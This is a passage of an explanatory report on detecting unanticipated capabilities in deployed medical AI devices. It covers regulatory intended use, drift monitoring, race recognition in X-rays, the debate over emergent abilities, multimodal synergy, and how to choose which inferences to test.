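# Detecting new capabilities in medical AI systems after deployment

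## Medical AI that can infer more than it was cleared to infer

A medical AI system is software that uses patient data to produce something a clinician can use, such as a draft report or a risk score. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these systems as medical devices and reviews each one for a stated purpose. The underlying model has often learned more than that purpose requires. After training on very large collections of images and records, it may be able to infer things about patients that its manufacturer never tested and its regulator never reviewed. Some of these inferences would be useful and others intrusive, but the people responsible for the system cannot weigh them until they know the model can make them.

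An inference here is a conclusion about a patient drawn from the data supplied: a diagnosis, a risk, an identity or a personal trait. A capability is something a system can do at better than chance under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Performance is how well the system does a task that somebody has already defined. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system with a reliable AUC of 0.60 for some trait has the capability but performs poorly. A hospital might ignore a signal that weak for a diagnosis but still care about it for a trait that should play no part in treatment.

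### Clinical multimodal models and intended use

A clinical multimodal model accepts several types of input, or modalities, such as X-rays, ECGs, clinical notes and laboratory results. In a common design, an encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model. A language model then combines the embeddings with the user's written instruction to produce text. Because the output is free text, the same model can describe a rib fracture or answer a question about prognosis, and its design does not restrict it to either task. Many manufacturers build on a foundation model, a large general model that often comes from another company.

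A device's intended use is the purpose for which the manufacturer markets it and the regulator has reviewed it. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing to one already on sale. A company that claims its model finds lung nodules therefore supplies data on lung nodules, and it has little reason to look into what else the model could find.

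European device law works in a similar order. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, call it "forward-walking": the manufacturer defines the intended use, estimates and reduces the risks attached to it, then monitors. They argue that this order breaks down once users can type instructions. For example, a general practitioner uploads chest X-rays and records to a tool meant for suspected lung cancer. A colleague then asks the same tool to rule out a lung abscess from the X-ray and the patient's notes. The tool is now distinguishing one lung disease from another, a use nobody specified. Onitiu and colleagues call this a "new intended use", but "new use" is safer because a user cannot change what the manufacturer intended. Either way, a single sentence from a user can take the product outside everything the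 manufacturer tested.

In a hypothetical case, FDA clears an AI system to draft chest X-ray reports, which a radiologist corrects and signs. At the time of clearance, the system receives only the image and the radiologist's instruction. A year later, a hospital connects it to laboratory results and clinical notes so that the drafts can take account of a recent infection or an old operation. With these inputs, the system can also estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, which it could do no better than chance from the X-ray alone. Nobody requested this estimate and no screen displays it, but a doctor who asked for it would get a good answer, and it might affect the wording of drafts even if nobody asks.

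### Why the deployed configuration is the thing to study

The connection changed the product's deployed configuration, which consists of the model version and its prompts, retrieval, tools, connected data and safeguards. It did not change the model itself, so the model files from before and after would be identical.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that one base model can support very different kinds of systems. When a product runs, its software combines the user's request, any retrieved documents and any tool results into one input. The model returns probabilities for the next piece of text, a separate rule picks from among them, and filters may then block the result. Lin therefore advises stating the tools, the surrounding software and the selection rule whenever one describes a capability. The article is a conceptual argument and includes no experiments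 on medical products. According to Mondaq's summary, however, an FDA (2026) discussion paper on generative devices likewise counts changes to prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and user interfaces, as well as to the underlying model, among those that could affect a device.

Testing the foundation model alone can therefore mislead. The test may find an ability that the product's filters block, or miss one that depends on a hospital's own data feed, as the mortality estimate does.

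### Four ways a capability becomes new to its overseers

A capability can be new to a system's overseers (the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator) even if the model already had it. It helps to distinguish the ways a capability can become new to them, because they leave different evidence.

A latent capability is one that a system has at release but that ordinary use does not reveal. The hypothetical drafting system might already be able to estimate a patient's age at release but never include an estimate in its drafts, since radiology reports rarely call for one. No later event signals the capability, so people will find it only if they look for it.

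Users may also discover how to elicit a capability. For example, a radiologist might find that a certain wording, or a few worked examples pasted into the prompt, gets the system to comment on bone loss, and colleagues might copy the method. The system may well have had this ability already, but people now rely on it, and the hospital's usage records may contain evidence of this.

The manufacturer or the supplier of the foundation model may also update the model to a version that can do more, while the product's label stays the same. Mondaq highlights the awkward case in which the device manufacturer does not control when or how the supplier changes the model.

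Lastly, someone may connect a new data source or tool, as the hospital did with its laboratory results. The added data may contain the answer outright, for example in a note that mentions a terminal diagnosis. They may also enable a combined-input capability, which appears only when the model receives two or more data types together. Updates and new connections at least happen on known dates, so overseers have an obvious time to test.

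### Why drift monitoring misses all four

Hospitals and manufacturers already monitor AI after release by looking for drift, which is change over time in the data or in the system's performance on a known task. Staff choose a task, record the system's accuracy at release, collect later cases for which the true answer is known, recompute the accuracy at intervals and investigate if it falls below a limit. Some monitors instead track the inputs, such as the share of X-rays from portable machines. FDA's discussion paper describes post-market monitoring partly as a possible way to identify degradation that results from changes in patients, data environments or underlying models.

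Such a monitor needs a named task with known answers, and an unsuspected capability has neither. Its alarm is also set to catch declines in performance, not gains. Suppose the drafting system detects 90% of collapsed lungs in both January and June, but its AUC for death within a year rises from 0.50 to 0.80 in March, when the laboratory feed goes live. The monitoring chart would stay flat. A monitor of inputs might register the new feed, but the hospital ordered the feed, so its staff would dismiss the alarm as expected. If the new data also improved the drafts, the chart would rise, but people seldom investigate improvements.

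Drift monitoring cannot detect latent capabilities for a more basic reason. It looks for change, and these capabilities may stay the same between release and discovery. Hospitals still need drift monitoring to check whether the system performs its intended task, but a hospital that relies on it alone will not learn what else the system can do.

### Race recognition in medical images

The best-known unsuspected inference in medical AI is of a patient's race. In July 2021, a team led by Judy Gichoya of Emory University posted a preprint entitled *Reading Race*. According to Ridley (2022), in *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*, the paper changed considerably during several rounds of peer review but reached the same conclusions when it appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In the published version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee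 and colleagues (2022) asked whether standard image models could recognise a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which radiologists had tacitly assumed was almost impossible.

The team mainly used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and Emory's own (90,518), together about 680,000 images. Smaller collections covered chest CT, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. The team trained ordinary neural networks on images labelled Asian, Black or White, then tested them on patients held back from the same collection and on other hospitals' collections. For chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on held-back patients and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other hospitals' collections. On the other image types, the networks only had to distinguish Black from White patients. A network trained on one set of chest CTs reached 0.87 and 0.90 on two others, and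 a network reached 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether simpler cues could explain the result. If the model were inferring race from body build, for example, body-mass index alone should predict race nearly as well as the image does. Removing a suspected cue from the images should also lower the AUC if the model relies on it.

| Suspected cue | What the team tested | AUC for race |
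|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density alone; density with age | 0.54; 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Images with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Images with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several at once | Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The ability did not depend on differences between machines or sites either, since it persisted in networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. However, when the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was 0.75, well below the other figures. The team also concedes that clipping bright areas may have left some bone in the images.

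Further experiments degraded the images to find out where the information lay. A low-pass filter keeps an image's low spatial frequencies, which carry coarse structure such as the outline of the heart. Performance held up until this filter had removed nearly all visible detail. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, which carry fine texture. Performance stayed high on filtered images with no discernible anatomy, which the team's radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it stayed above chance. Performance on one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as on the whole. Blurring reduced performance more, to AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72. The team could not tie the ability to any region or feature, and concluded that removing it by editing the images was unlikely to work.

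The researchers trained their networks to recognise race. This showed what the images contain and what an ordinary network can learn from them, but not that a device sold to find pneumonia also learns to recognise race. In their discussion, the researchers went further and wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that produce unequal outcomes, but they acknowledged that the study established no new disparities.

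Later studies have been more careful about that step. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, stress that a model that can learn race does not necessarily use it. They froze a network trained only to diagnose disease and trained a small race classifier on its output, which reached an AUC of 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR. The 2022 test reached 0.97 but used different racial groups and sampling, so the difference is only a rough guide. Race can be easier to detect in larger models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, predicted race from embeddings with an average AUC of 0.83, although removing the linear signal for race hardly affected disease prediction.

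The cause also seems clearer now. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lies in grey levels instead of anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of how many pixels have each shade was enough to identify race, with all structure discarded. They also cite 2024 work by William Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the patient's position for the X-ray contribute heavily. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and that the race predictions carried over poorly between hospitals.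 It also reports evidence that the race predictions relied on known confounders.

All this weakens the original claim that imaging-related proxies played no part. It is hardly reassuring for an overseer, because a capability that depends on how a hospital takes its images could strengthen or fade when the hospital buys a new machine. The problem also extends beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Gichoya and colleagues observed in 2022 that regulators had no strong process for identifying such capabilities in a model, and this observation has held up better than their explanation of the mechanism.

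### The dispute over emergence

For the purposes of oversight, an emergent capability is one that nobody trained for or predicted and that people first notice after training or release. Research on language models has used the word more narrowly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

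Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens (words or parts of words) in a row and gives credit only for a perfect answer. If a model gets each token right with independent probability *p*, its chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises from 60% to 80% to 95% as models grow, the score rises from under 1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the underlying skill improved steadily. When Schaeffer and his co-authors scored the same outputs with metrics that give partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

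In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how well they predict text, instead of by their size. On some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with smooth metrics. In the same year, Schaeffer and a larger group found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because the scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all, and performance remains hard to predict.

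The dispute matters less to a hospital than it might seem, because new abilities can surprise it either way. If abilities arrive abruptly, tests of last year's model are a poor guide to this year's. If they grow smoothly, a hospital that uses an all-or-nothing score will still be surprised. The sceptics' account does support using graded measures such as the AUC, which can detect a capability while it is still weak. But no metric helps with a task that nobody tests for. Standard networks could recognise race without any leap in scale, and this surprised people because few had thought to test for it.

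### What is on the market in late 2026

The number of devices this could apply to is growing fast. FDA had authorised 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026. A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), counts 1,614 entries after FDA's update of 4 September, with radiology still at 76%. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that about 96.7% came through the 510(k) route. It also cites a review of 521 authorised devices, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial, so the evidence is often limited even for the intended use.

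Generative products, which write text or hold a conversation, are only beginning to arrive. FDA has given several of them breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. RecovryAI received it in March 2026 for an application that patients use directly. Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist, received it the same month. In June, Aidoc announced that its First Read, which also drafts X-ray reports, had received it too. Both X-ray products are close to the invented drafting system.

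Sources disagree on whether FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June the company UpDoc announced what it described as the first clearance of software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates that clearance, K253281, to 23 December 2025.

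FDA's records confirm the clearance but are less clear about what the product contains. According to the indications for use in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the product gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, following a treatment plan that their healthcare provider has specified. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry classes it as a drug dose calculator. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a language model that conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm that sets the dose. Most likely, one cleared device does contain a language model, in a deliberately narrow role, and the Congressional Research Service was writing two weeks before the company made this widely known.

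Outsiders cannot easily tell which medical devices are built on a general-purpose model. As of July 2025, FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* did not yet identify devices with language-model functions. The agency said that a future update would do so, and it encouraged manufacturers to disclose these functions in their public summaries. Without such disclosure, a hospital that wants to know this about its own devices has to ask the manufacturer.

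## Why capabilities that need several data types are hard to see

A medical AI system may be able to infer something from several data sources together that it cannot infer from any one of them. When a hospital connects a new source, the obvious check is to test what the model can infer from that source alone, which would miss such a capability even if every source were tested this way. Better tests of the separate sources would not help, because no single source contains all the information the inference needs.

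### A condition that neither finding reveals

Suppose an X-ray finding and an ECG finding are each abnormal in half of all patients, independently of each other. A condition is present when exactly one of them is abnormal. A quarter of patients then have two abnormal findings and a quarter have none, and neither group has the condition. The other half all have it.

Suppose patients have a condition when either their X-ray or their ECG is abnormal, but not both. Half of the patients with an abnormal X-ray have a normal ECG and therefore have the condition, and the other half do not. Patients with a normal X-ray split the same way, so a tester who has only the X-rays can do no better than guess. The same is true for a tester who has only the ECGs, but a tester with both gets every patient right.

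Real data are noisier. If the rule is wrong for a random 10% of patients, a tester who has both findings still gets 90% right.

| Data available | Accuracy, no noise | Information, no noise | Accuracy, 10% noise | Information, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray finding | 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| ECG finding | 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Both | 100% | 1 bit | 90% | about 0.53 bits |

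Suppose a model could infer a condition only by combining X-rays and ECGs. An overseer who tested it on each data type separately would conclude that it could not infer the condition. If patients would rather keep that condition private, the overseer would judge the system harmless without having tested the capability that threatens their privacy.

The example depends on each finding being abnormal in exactly half of patients. If each were abnormal in 30% of patients, 70% of those with an abnormal X-ray would have the condition, compared with 30% of the rest. The X-ray alone would then have an AUC of about 0.67, which a competent test would detect. Total invisibility is therefore probably uncommon for yes-or-no findings. It is easier to produce with measurements that vary around a typical value, since half of patients lie above the median by definition. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable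 sensors, simulates a case in which the answer depends on whether a heart-rate signal and a brain signal deviate in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Cardiologists already use a milder version of the pattern. A thick heart wall on ultrasound often goes with large electrical signals on the ECG. When the wall is thick but the signals are small, they consider amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. Each finding alone is some evidence of the disease, but the combination is much stronger.

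### Mutual information and its decomposition

The bits in the table measure mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For a finding X and a condition Y, the formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. An abnormal X-ray and the condition occur together in 25% of patients, which is exactly 50% of 50%. The fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the same holds for every other pair, so the X-ray carries 0 bits. When X stands for both findings, each of the four patterns occurs in a quarter of patients and always with the same answer. Every fraction is then 2, every logarithm is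 1, and the total is 1 bit. The 10% noise leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and hence 0.53 bits of information.

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are entirely independent (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*). It is therefore above zero even for curved relationships that ordinary correlation can miss. This is why no analysis of the X-rays alone would recover the condition in the example.

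Mutual information gives the total that two data types carry, but not how they share it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the total into parts, a method now called partial information decomposition. Redundant information (R) is available from either data type. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergy (S) is available only from the two together. Liardi and colleagues compare synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, since a reader needs both to learn anything. For data types X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the parts satisfy three equations:

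I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

The left-hand sides can be measured, at least in principle. In the two-finding example, the second and third are zero. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, which leaves S = 1 bit.

In most cases, the three equations are not enough to determine the four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives synergy minus redundancy (S − R), so redundancy can hide synergy. If an X-ray and a set of blood tests together provide exactly as much information as the sum of what each provides alone, synergy and redundancy may both be zero, or they may be equal and cancel out. Calculating them separately requires a further definition.

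### Rival definitions of synergy

In 2010, Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Critics soon found a case where this definition gives an odd result. Two independent yes-or-no findings divide patients into four groups, and the target is the patient's group. Intuitively, each finding contributes its own bit and the two don't overlap. The 2010 measure instead gives one bit of redundancy, which by the equations above also implies one bit of synergy. Other measures give zero for both.

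Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to measuring synergy, with no consensus on the best. Further work may not produce one, because some of the properties people want in a measure are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, avoid negative parts and give the intuitive answer in cases like the four groups. An overseer who reads that two data types have "0.1 bits of synergy" therefore needs to know which definition produced the figure.

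One definition of synergy suits oversight particularly well because it counts exactly the information that separate tests can never establish. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adopted it when applying the decomposition to multimodal data. The method starts from how X₁ and X₂ each relate to the target, which is all that separate tests could reveal. Among the many joint patterns consistent with those two relationships, it finds the one in which the two data types together carry the least information about the target. Synergy is whatever information the real data carry above that minimum. In the two-finding example, the separate tests are consistent with a coin toss deciding the condition. The minimum is therefore 0 bits, so the whole bit is synergy.

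Synergy is usually only part of the total information. If the condition required both findings to be abnormal, Liang and colleagues' method would give 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Testing either finding alone would reveal the capability but greatly understate it.

These quantities are harder to estimate from real records than to define. Liang and colleagues built two estimators, an exact one for data with a few categories and one that uses neural networks for images and signals. Both gave the right answers on simple rules like exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. On a more complicated artificial dataset, where all 0.56 bits of information came from synergy, their synergy estimates were only 0.14 and 0.15 bits. The results also depend on how the data are represented. When the team converted a pair of measurements to a distance and an angle,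 the total stayed the same but the split between the parts changed. Published synergy figures are therefore best read as rough indications.

### The number of combinations

Testing combinations directly avoids these disputes about definition, but there are a lot of combinations. A set of k data types has 2ᵏ subsets. Leaving out the empty one and the k single types gives

2ᵏ − k − 1

combinations of two or more. A hospital system that receives X-rays, ECGs, clinical notes, laboratory results, vital signs and medication records has six types and therefore 57 combinations. If the overseers have 40 target inferences in mind, they face 2,280 tests. A seventh data type would raise the number of combinations to 120. Even if the model had none of the 40 capabilities, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 114 alarms.

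Testing only pairs reduces the count to 15 combinations, or 600 tests, but it can fail for the same reason as testing single types. Suppose there is a third finding in addition to the first two, and the condition is present when an odd number of the three are abnormal. Any two findings are then uninformative, so the system needs all three to determine whether the condition is present.

One shortcut is to test only with all six data types connected, which takes 40 tests. This can miss a capability that exists for some pair of data types. Additional data never reduces the information available, but a model can perform worse when it has more inputs to handle. Hospitals also connect different subsets of the data, so a result for all six types does not show what the model can do at a site that uses three. Most overseers will need a shorter list of targets and an experiment that varies the inputs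 systematically.

### Missing records, missing labels and divided expertise

Even a short list of tests requires patients with the right data on record. *MoE-Health* (2025) found that only 37.4% of admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston, had every data type the study used. The proportion shrinks quickly as types are added. If each of six types were available for 70% of patients, and the gaps were independent, only 12% would have all six. The same constraint limits research cohorts. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) required every subject to have two kinds of brain scan, measurements from the scans and blood markers, which left 881 people.

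For rare conditions, the number of usable cases soon becomes too small. If 37.4% of 10,000 admissions had complete records, a condition present in 1% of those 3,740 admissions would supply about 37 positive cases. An AUC estimated from 37 positive cases is imprecise, so evaluators could easily miss a weak capability.

Patients with complete records are also unusual. Doctors order more tests when a patient worries them, so people with every data type are probably sicker than average, although few studies report the difference directly. *DISCERN* (2026) cites work that treats missing data as a clue to the patient's health, and warns that gains from combining data may not hold when researchers select patients differently. A capability found among patients with complete records might therefore be absent in the wider hospital population. A capability that exists mainly in the wider population,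 where the pattern of missing tests reveals the answer, would not appear in an evaluation limited to complete records.

The tester must also know the true answer for each patient. Hospitals record diagnoses and treatments because they need them for care and billing, but they have little reason to record other traits that a model might infer. To test the hypothetical drafting system, the hospital would have to find out which patients died within a year, including those who died outside the hospital. It would probably do that only if it already suspected that the model could predict death.

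Human reviewers are also unlikely to notice these capabilities, because medical expertise is largely divided by data type. A radiologist who checks the drafts can tell whether the text describes the X-ray correctly, while a cardiologist reads the ECG. If the model based a conclusion on both, each specialist would look for the reason in the data they know and find nothing remarkable.

### What the data contain and what a model can use

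Synergy is a property of the data, so its presence does not show that a system has a capability. A model can receive data with a great deal of synergy and fail to use it.

The simplest way to combine findings is to give each a number of points, add them up, and diagnose the condition if the total passes a threshold. No choice of points works for the two-finding example. If either abnormal finding alone is enough to cross the threshold, both together will cross it too, but patients with both do not have the condition. The model has to represent the combination, for instance by multiplying one input by the other. *BioSync* notes that two common designs cannot do this. One makes a separate prediction from each data type and then takes a vote, and the other joins the inputs end to end and applies a linear formula.

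Liang and colleagues trained ten kinds of model, which on average captured 0.41 bits of redundancy but only 0.21 bits of synergy. A model that added up its inputs captured 0.09 bits of synergy, while one that multiplied features of the different data types captured 0.33. Model design also affects results on medical data. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) compared two ways of combining chest X-rays with hospital records for the same patients. One reached an AUC of 0.776 and the other 0.833.

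General models that accept images and text often rely heavily on the text. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) tested 26 openly available models on multiple-choice questions, first with both the image and the text, then with one or the other replaced by noise, and decomposed the information behind the answers. On PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, the models showed little synergy and relied heavily on information from language. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a similar pattern in 20 models, with the text alone accounting for over 60% of the information on that set. Neither result means that medical images and text have little synergy, and Xiu and colleagues say that their profiles describe how models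 behave and do not label the datasets.

An overseer should therefore be careful with a negative result, which may mean that the data contain nothing to find, or only that this version of the model cannot combine them. Xiu and colleagues also followed one model, LLaVA-1.5, through its training and found that its use of synergy developed mainly during visual instruction tuning, when developers train a model to follow written requests about images. A supplier that retrains a foundation model could thus give a medical product a capability that depends on combining data types, even if the hospital's data do not change.

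### What medical studies have measured

Many medical studies report that combining data types improves prediction. Most of the gains are small, and they usually seem to come from adding separate signals together.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, used MIMIC-IV data on 73,181 intensive care stays to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of each stay. Demographic details and vital signs gave an AUC of 0.878. Adding chest X-rays raised it to 0.880, and adding radiology reports instead raised it to 0.894. Adding both gave 0.892 at best, slightly less than adding the reports alone. The team suggests that missing data or a poor method of combining the data types may explain this. Redundancy is another likely reason, since a radiology report describes what a radiologist saw in the images.

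This benchmark shows no sign of synergy, but its method was poorly suited to detecting any. The team concatenated the embeddings and fed them to a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each data type and cannot represent interactions between them. They acknowledge that simple concatenation may miss complex interactions. X-rays contributed more among patients with no missing data, so the average over all patients probably understates the value of X-rays.

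*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports figures for each data type alone and for the combination. It compares a new model, MedCertAIn, with an earlier one, MedFuse. The last column below shows the combined AUC expected if the two signals simply add. It is calculated from the separate AUCs, assuming that the signals are independent within each group of patients and normally distributed.

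| Model | Records alone | X-ray alone | Both | Expected from addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.760 | 0.615 | 0.819 | 0.78 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.835 | 0.84 |

Synergy isn't needed to explain MedCertAIn's combined result. MedFuse gained more than addition would predict, which could indicate synergy, but its combined score is still below MedCertAIn's score from records alone. The records evidently contained information that MedFuse's records-only version missed, so at least part of its gain may come from better use of one data type. A large gain from combining data types is weak evidence of synergy unless the single-type models are as good as they can be.

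Some gains from combining data types also disappear at a new site. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) combined brain scans with clinical variables. One way of combining them was best at separating mild impairment from Alzheimer's disease in the original cohort, but in an independent cohort no combination consistently beat the models that used only one data type.

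Direct estimates of synergy vary with the disease. In intensive-care data from MIMIC, Liang and colleagues estimated 0.01 bits of synergy against 0.17 bits unique to one data type. For a type of brain tumour, genetic data carried nearly all the information about the patient's outlook, and microscope images of the tissue added almost nothing. But for pancreatic cancer, they estimated 0.15 bits of synergy, more than the 0.06 bits unique to the images or the 0.08 bits unique to the genetic data. The pancreatic cancer result is the best medical evidence of synergy among these studies, though it comes from only 209 patients and from estimators that were inaccurate on harder artificial data.

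*Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) studies symptoms rather than data types, so the comparison is looser. Synergy made up 6% of the information that symptoms carried about one another in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 8% in a group of Chinese students. Redundancy made up about half in both groups.

The evidence so far suggests that synergy in medicine is real but usually modest. Researchers have mostly measured it for outcomes such as death and dementia, which they chose because they expected the data to predict them. Synergy may be larger for targets that nobody has examined.

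Overseers also need to look for combinations without synergy, because weak signals add up. If six data types each had an AUC of 0.60 for some trait, and their signals were independent, a model that added them would reach about 0.73. Small tests of each data type alone might not distinguish its signal from noise. In other cases, one data type may be enough. In the hypothetical drafting system, the laboratory results might predict death within a year without the X-ray, and testing that new source alone would then have revealed the capability.

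### What people ask for once they can add images

A new type of input also changes what users ask a system to do. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, compared 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, with an equal number of text-only conversations. A language model summarised the task in each conversation, and another model turned each summary into an embedding, so that similar tasks lay close together. The team then measured how many tasks in one group lay far from every task in the other.

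By this measure, 76% of the tasks with images fell outside the range of the text-only tasks, while 43% of the text-only tasks fell outside the range of those with images. The imbalance remained when the team removed words such as "image" and "chart" from the summaries, and it also appeared in a separate set of ChatGPT conversations. Its size is much less certain. With a second method of detecting unusual tasks, between 4% and 30% of the tasks with images fell outside the text-only range, depending on the method's settings, although the share of text-only tasks outside the range of those with images was always below 1%.

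Many of the image tasks did not need an image. Two people reviewed 200 of the conversations and judged that 30% could not reasonably have been completed from text alone. In many of the others, users may have found a screenshot quicker than typing.

The study also compared use with 253 published benchmarks. The most common pairing in the conversations, at 8.4%, was applying knowledge and writing a substantial text. The benchmarks gave this pairing little coverage, and those that included it usually required only a short answer or explanation. Drafting a radiology report is roughly this kind of task, so a product could pass many image tests without anyone testing it on the kind of work its users want.

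The study is indirect evidence about medicine. The Copilot sample excluded business and educational accounts, so we can learn little from it about clinicians at work. The researchers worked from short summaries and never saw the images, and the data come from soon after Copilot began accepting images. Most importantly, the study recorded what people asked for and did not test what the model could infer. It gives a hospital reason to expect unfamiliar requests after it connects a new data type, but a capability that no user thinks to request would not appear in such records.

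## Deciding which inferences to test for

Overseers have to decide for themselves which inferences to test for. They cannot test for everything, because when a system receives six data types, testing for a single inference can require 57 tests, one for each combination of two or more types. The group that draws up the list should include a radiologist, a laboratory doctor, an engineer who knows which data the system receives, and someone who can speak for patients.

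### Where candidates come from

The team can start with what specialists already know about each input. A chest X-ray shows the heart, ribs and spine as well as the lungs, and clinical notes often mention drinking or family problems. But networks also pick up information that no specialist would look for. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which pneumonia classifiers identified the hospital of origin for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

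Published models are another source of candidates. Researchers have predicted, from chest X-rays alone, insurance type, type 2 diabetes, a severely thickened heart muscle and future healthcare costs. They usually trained a network for the purpose, as with race, but such a result is enough to put an inference on the list.

The team should also find out what the foundation model does in other products. Its training data are little help, because manufacturers often know little about them (Armoundas and Singh, 2026, *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*). Evaluations of related models are more useful. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) advises hospitals that find a weakness in one model to check similar models, since many share training text. For the same reason,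 a capability found in one model is worth testing for in similar models.

Users' requests can also suggest inferences to test for. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals reward staff who report their private uses of a model, which would otherwise stay hidden. Onitiu and colleagues explain that device law requires European manufacturers to describe "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so these manufacturers should already have some candidates on file.

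The team can also work backwards from harm by asking which conclusions about a patient would do serious damage if they were wrong, or if they were right and reached the wrong person. This can produce inferences to test for that nobody has published a model for, including some that would need several types of data.

### Grouping candidates by harm

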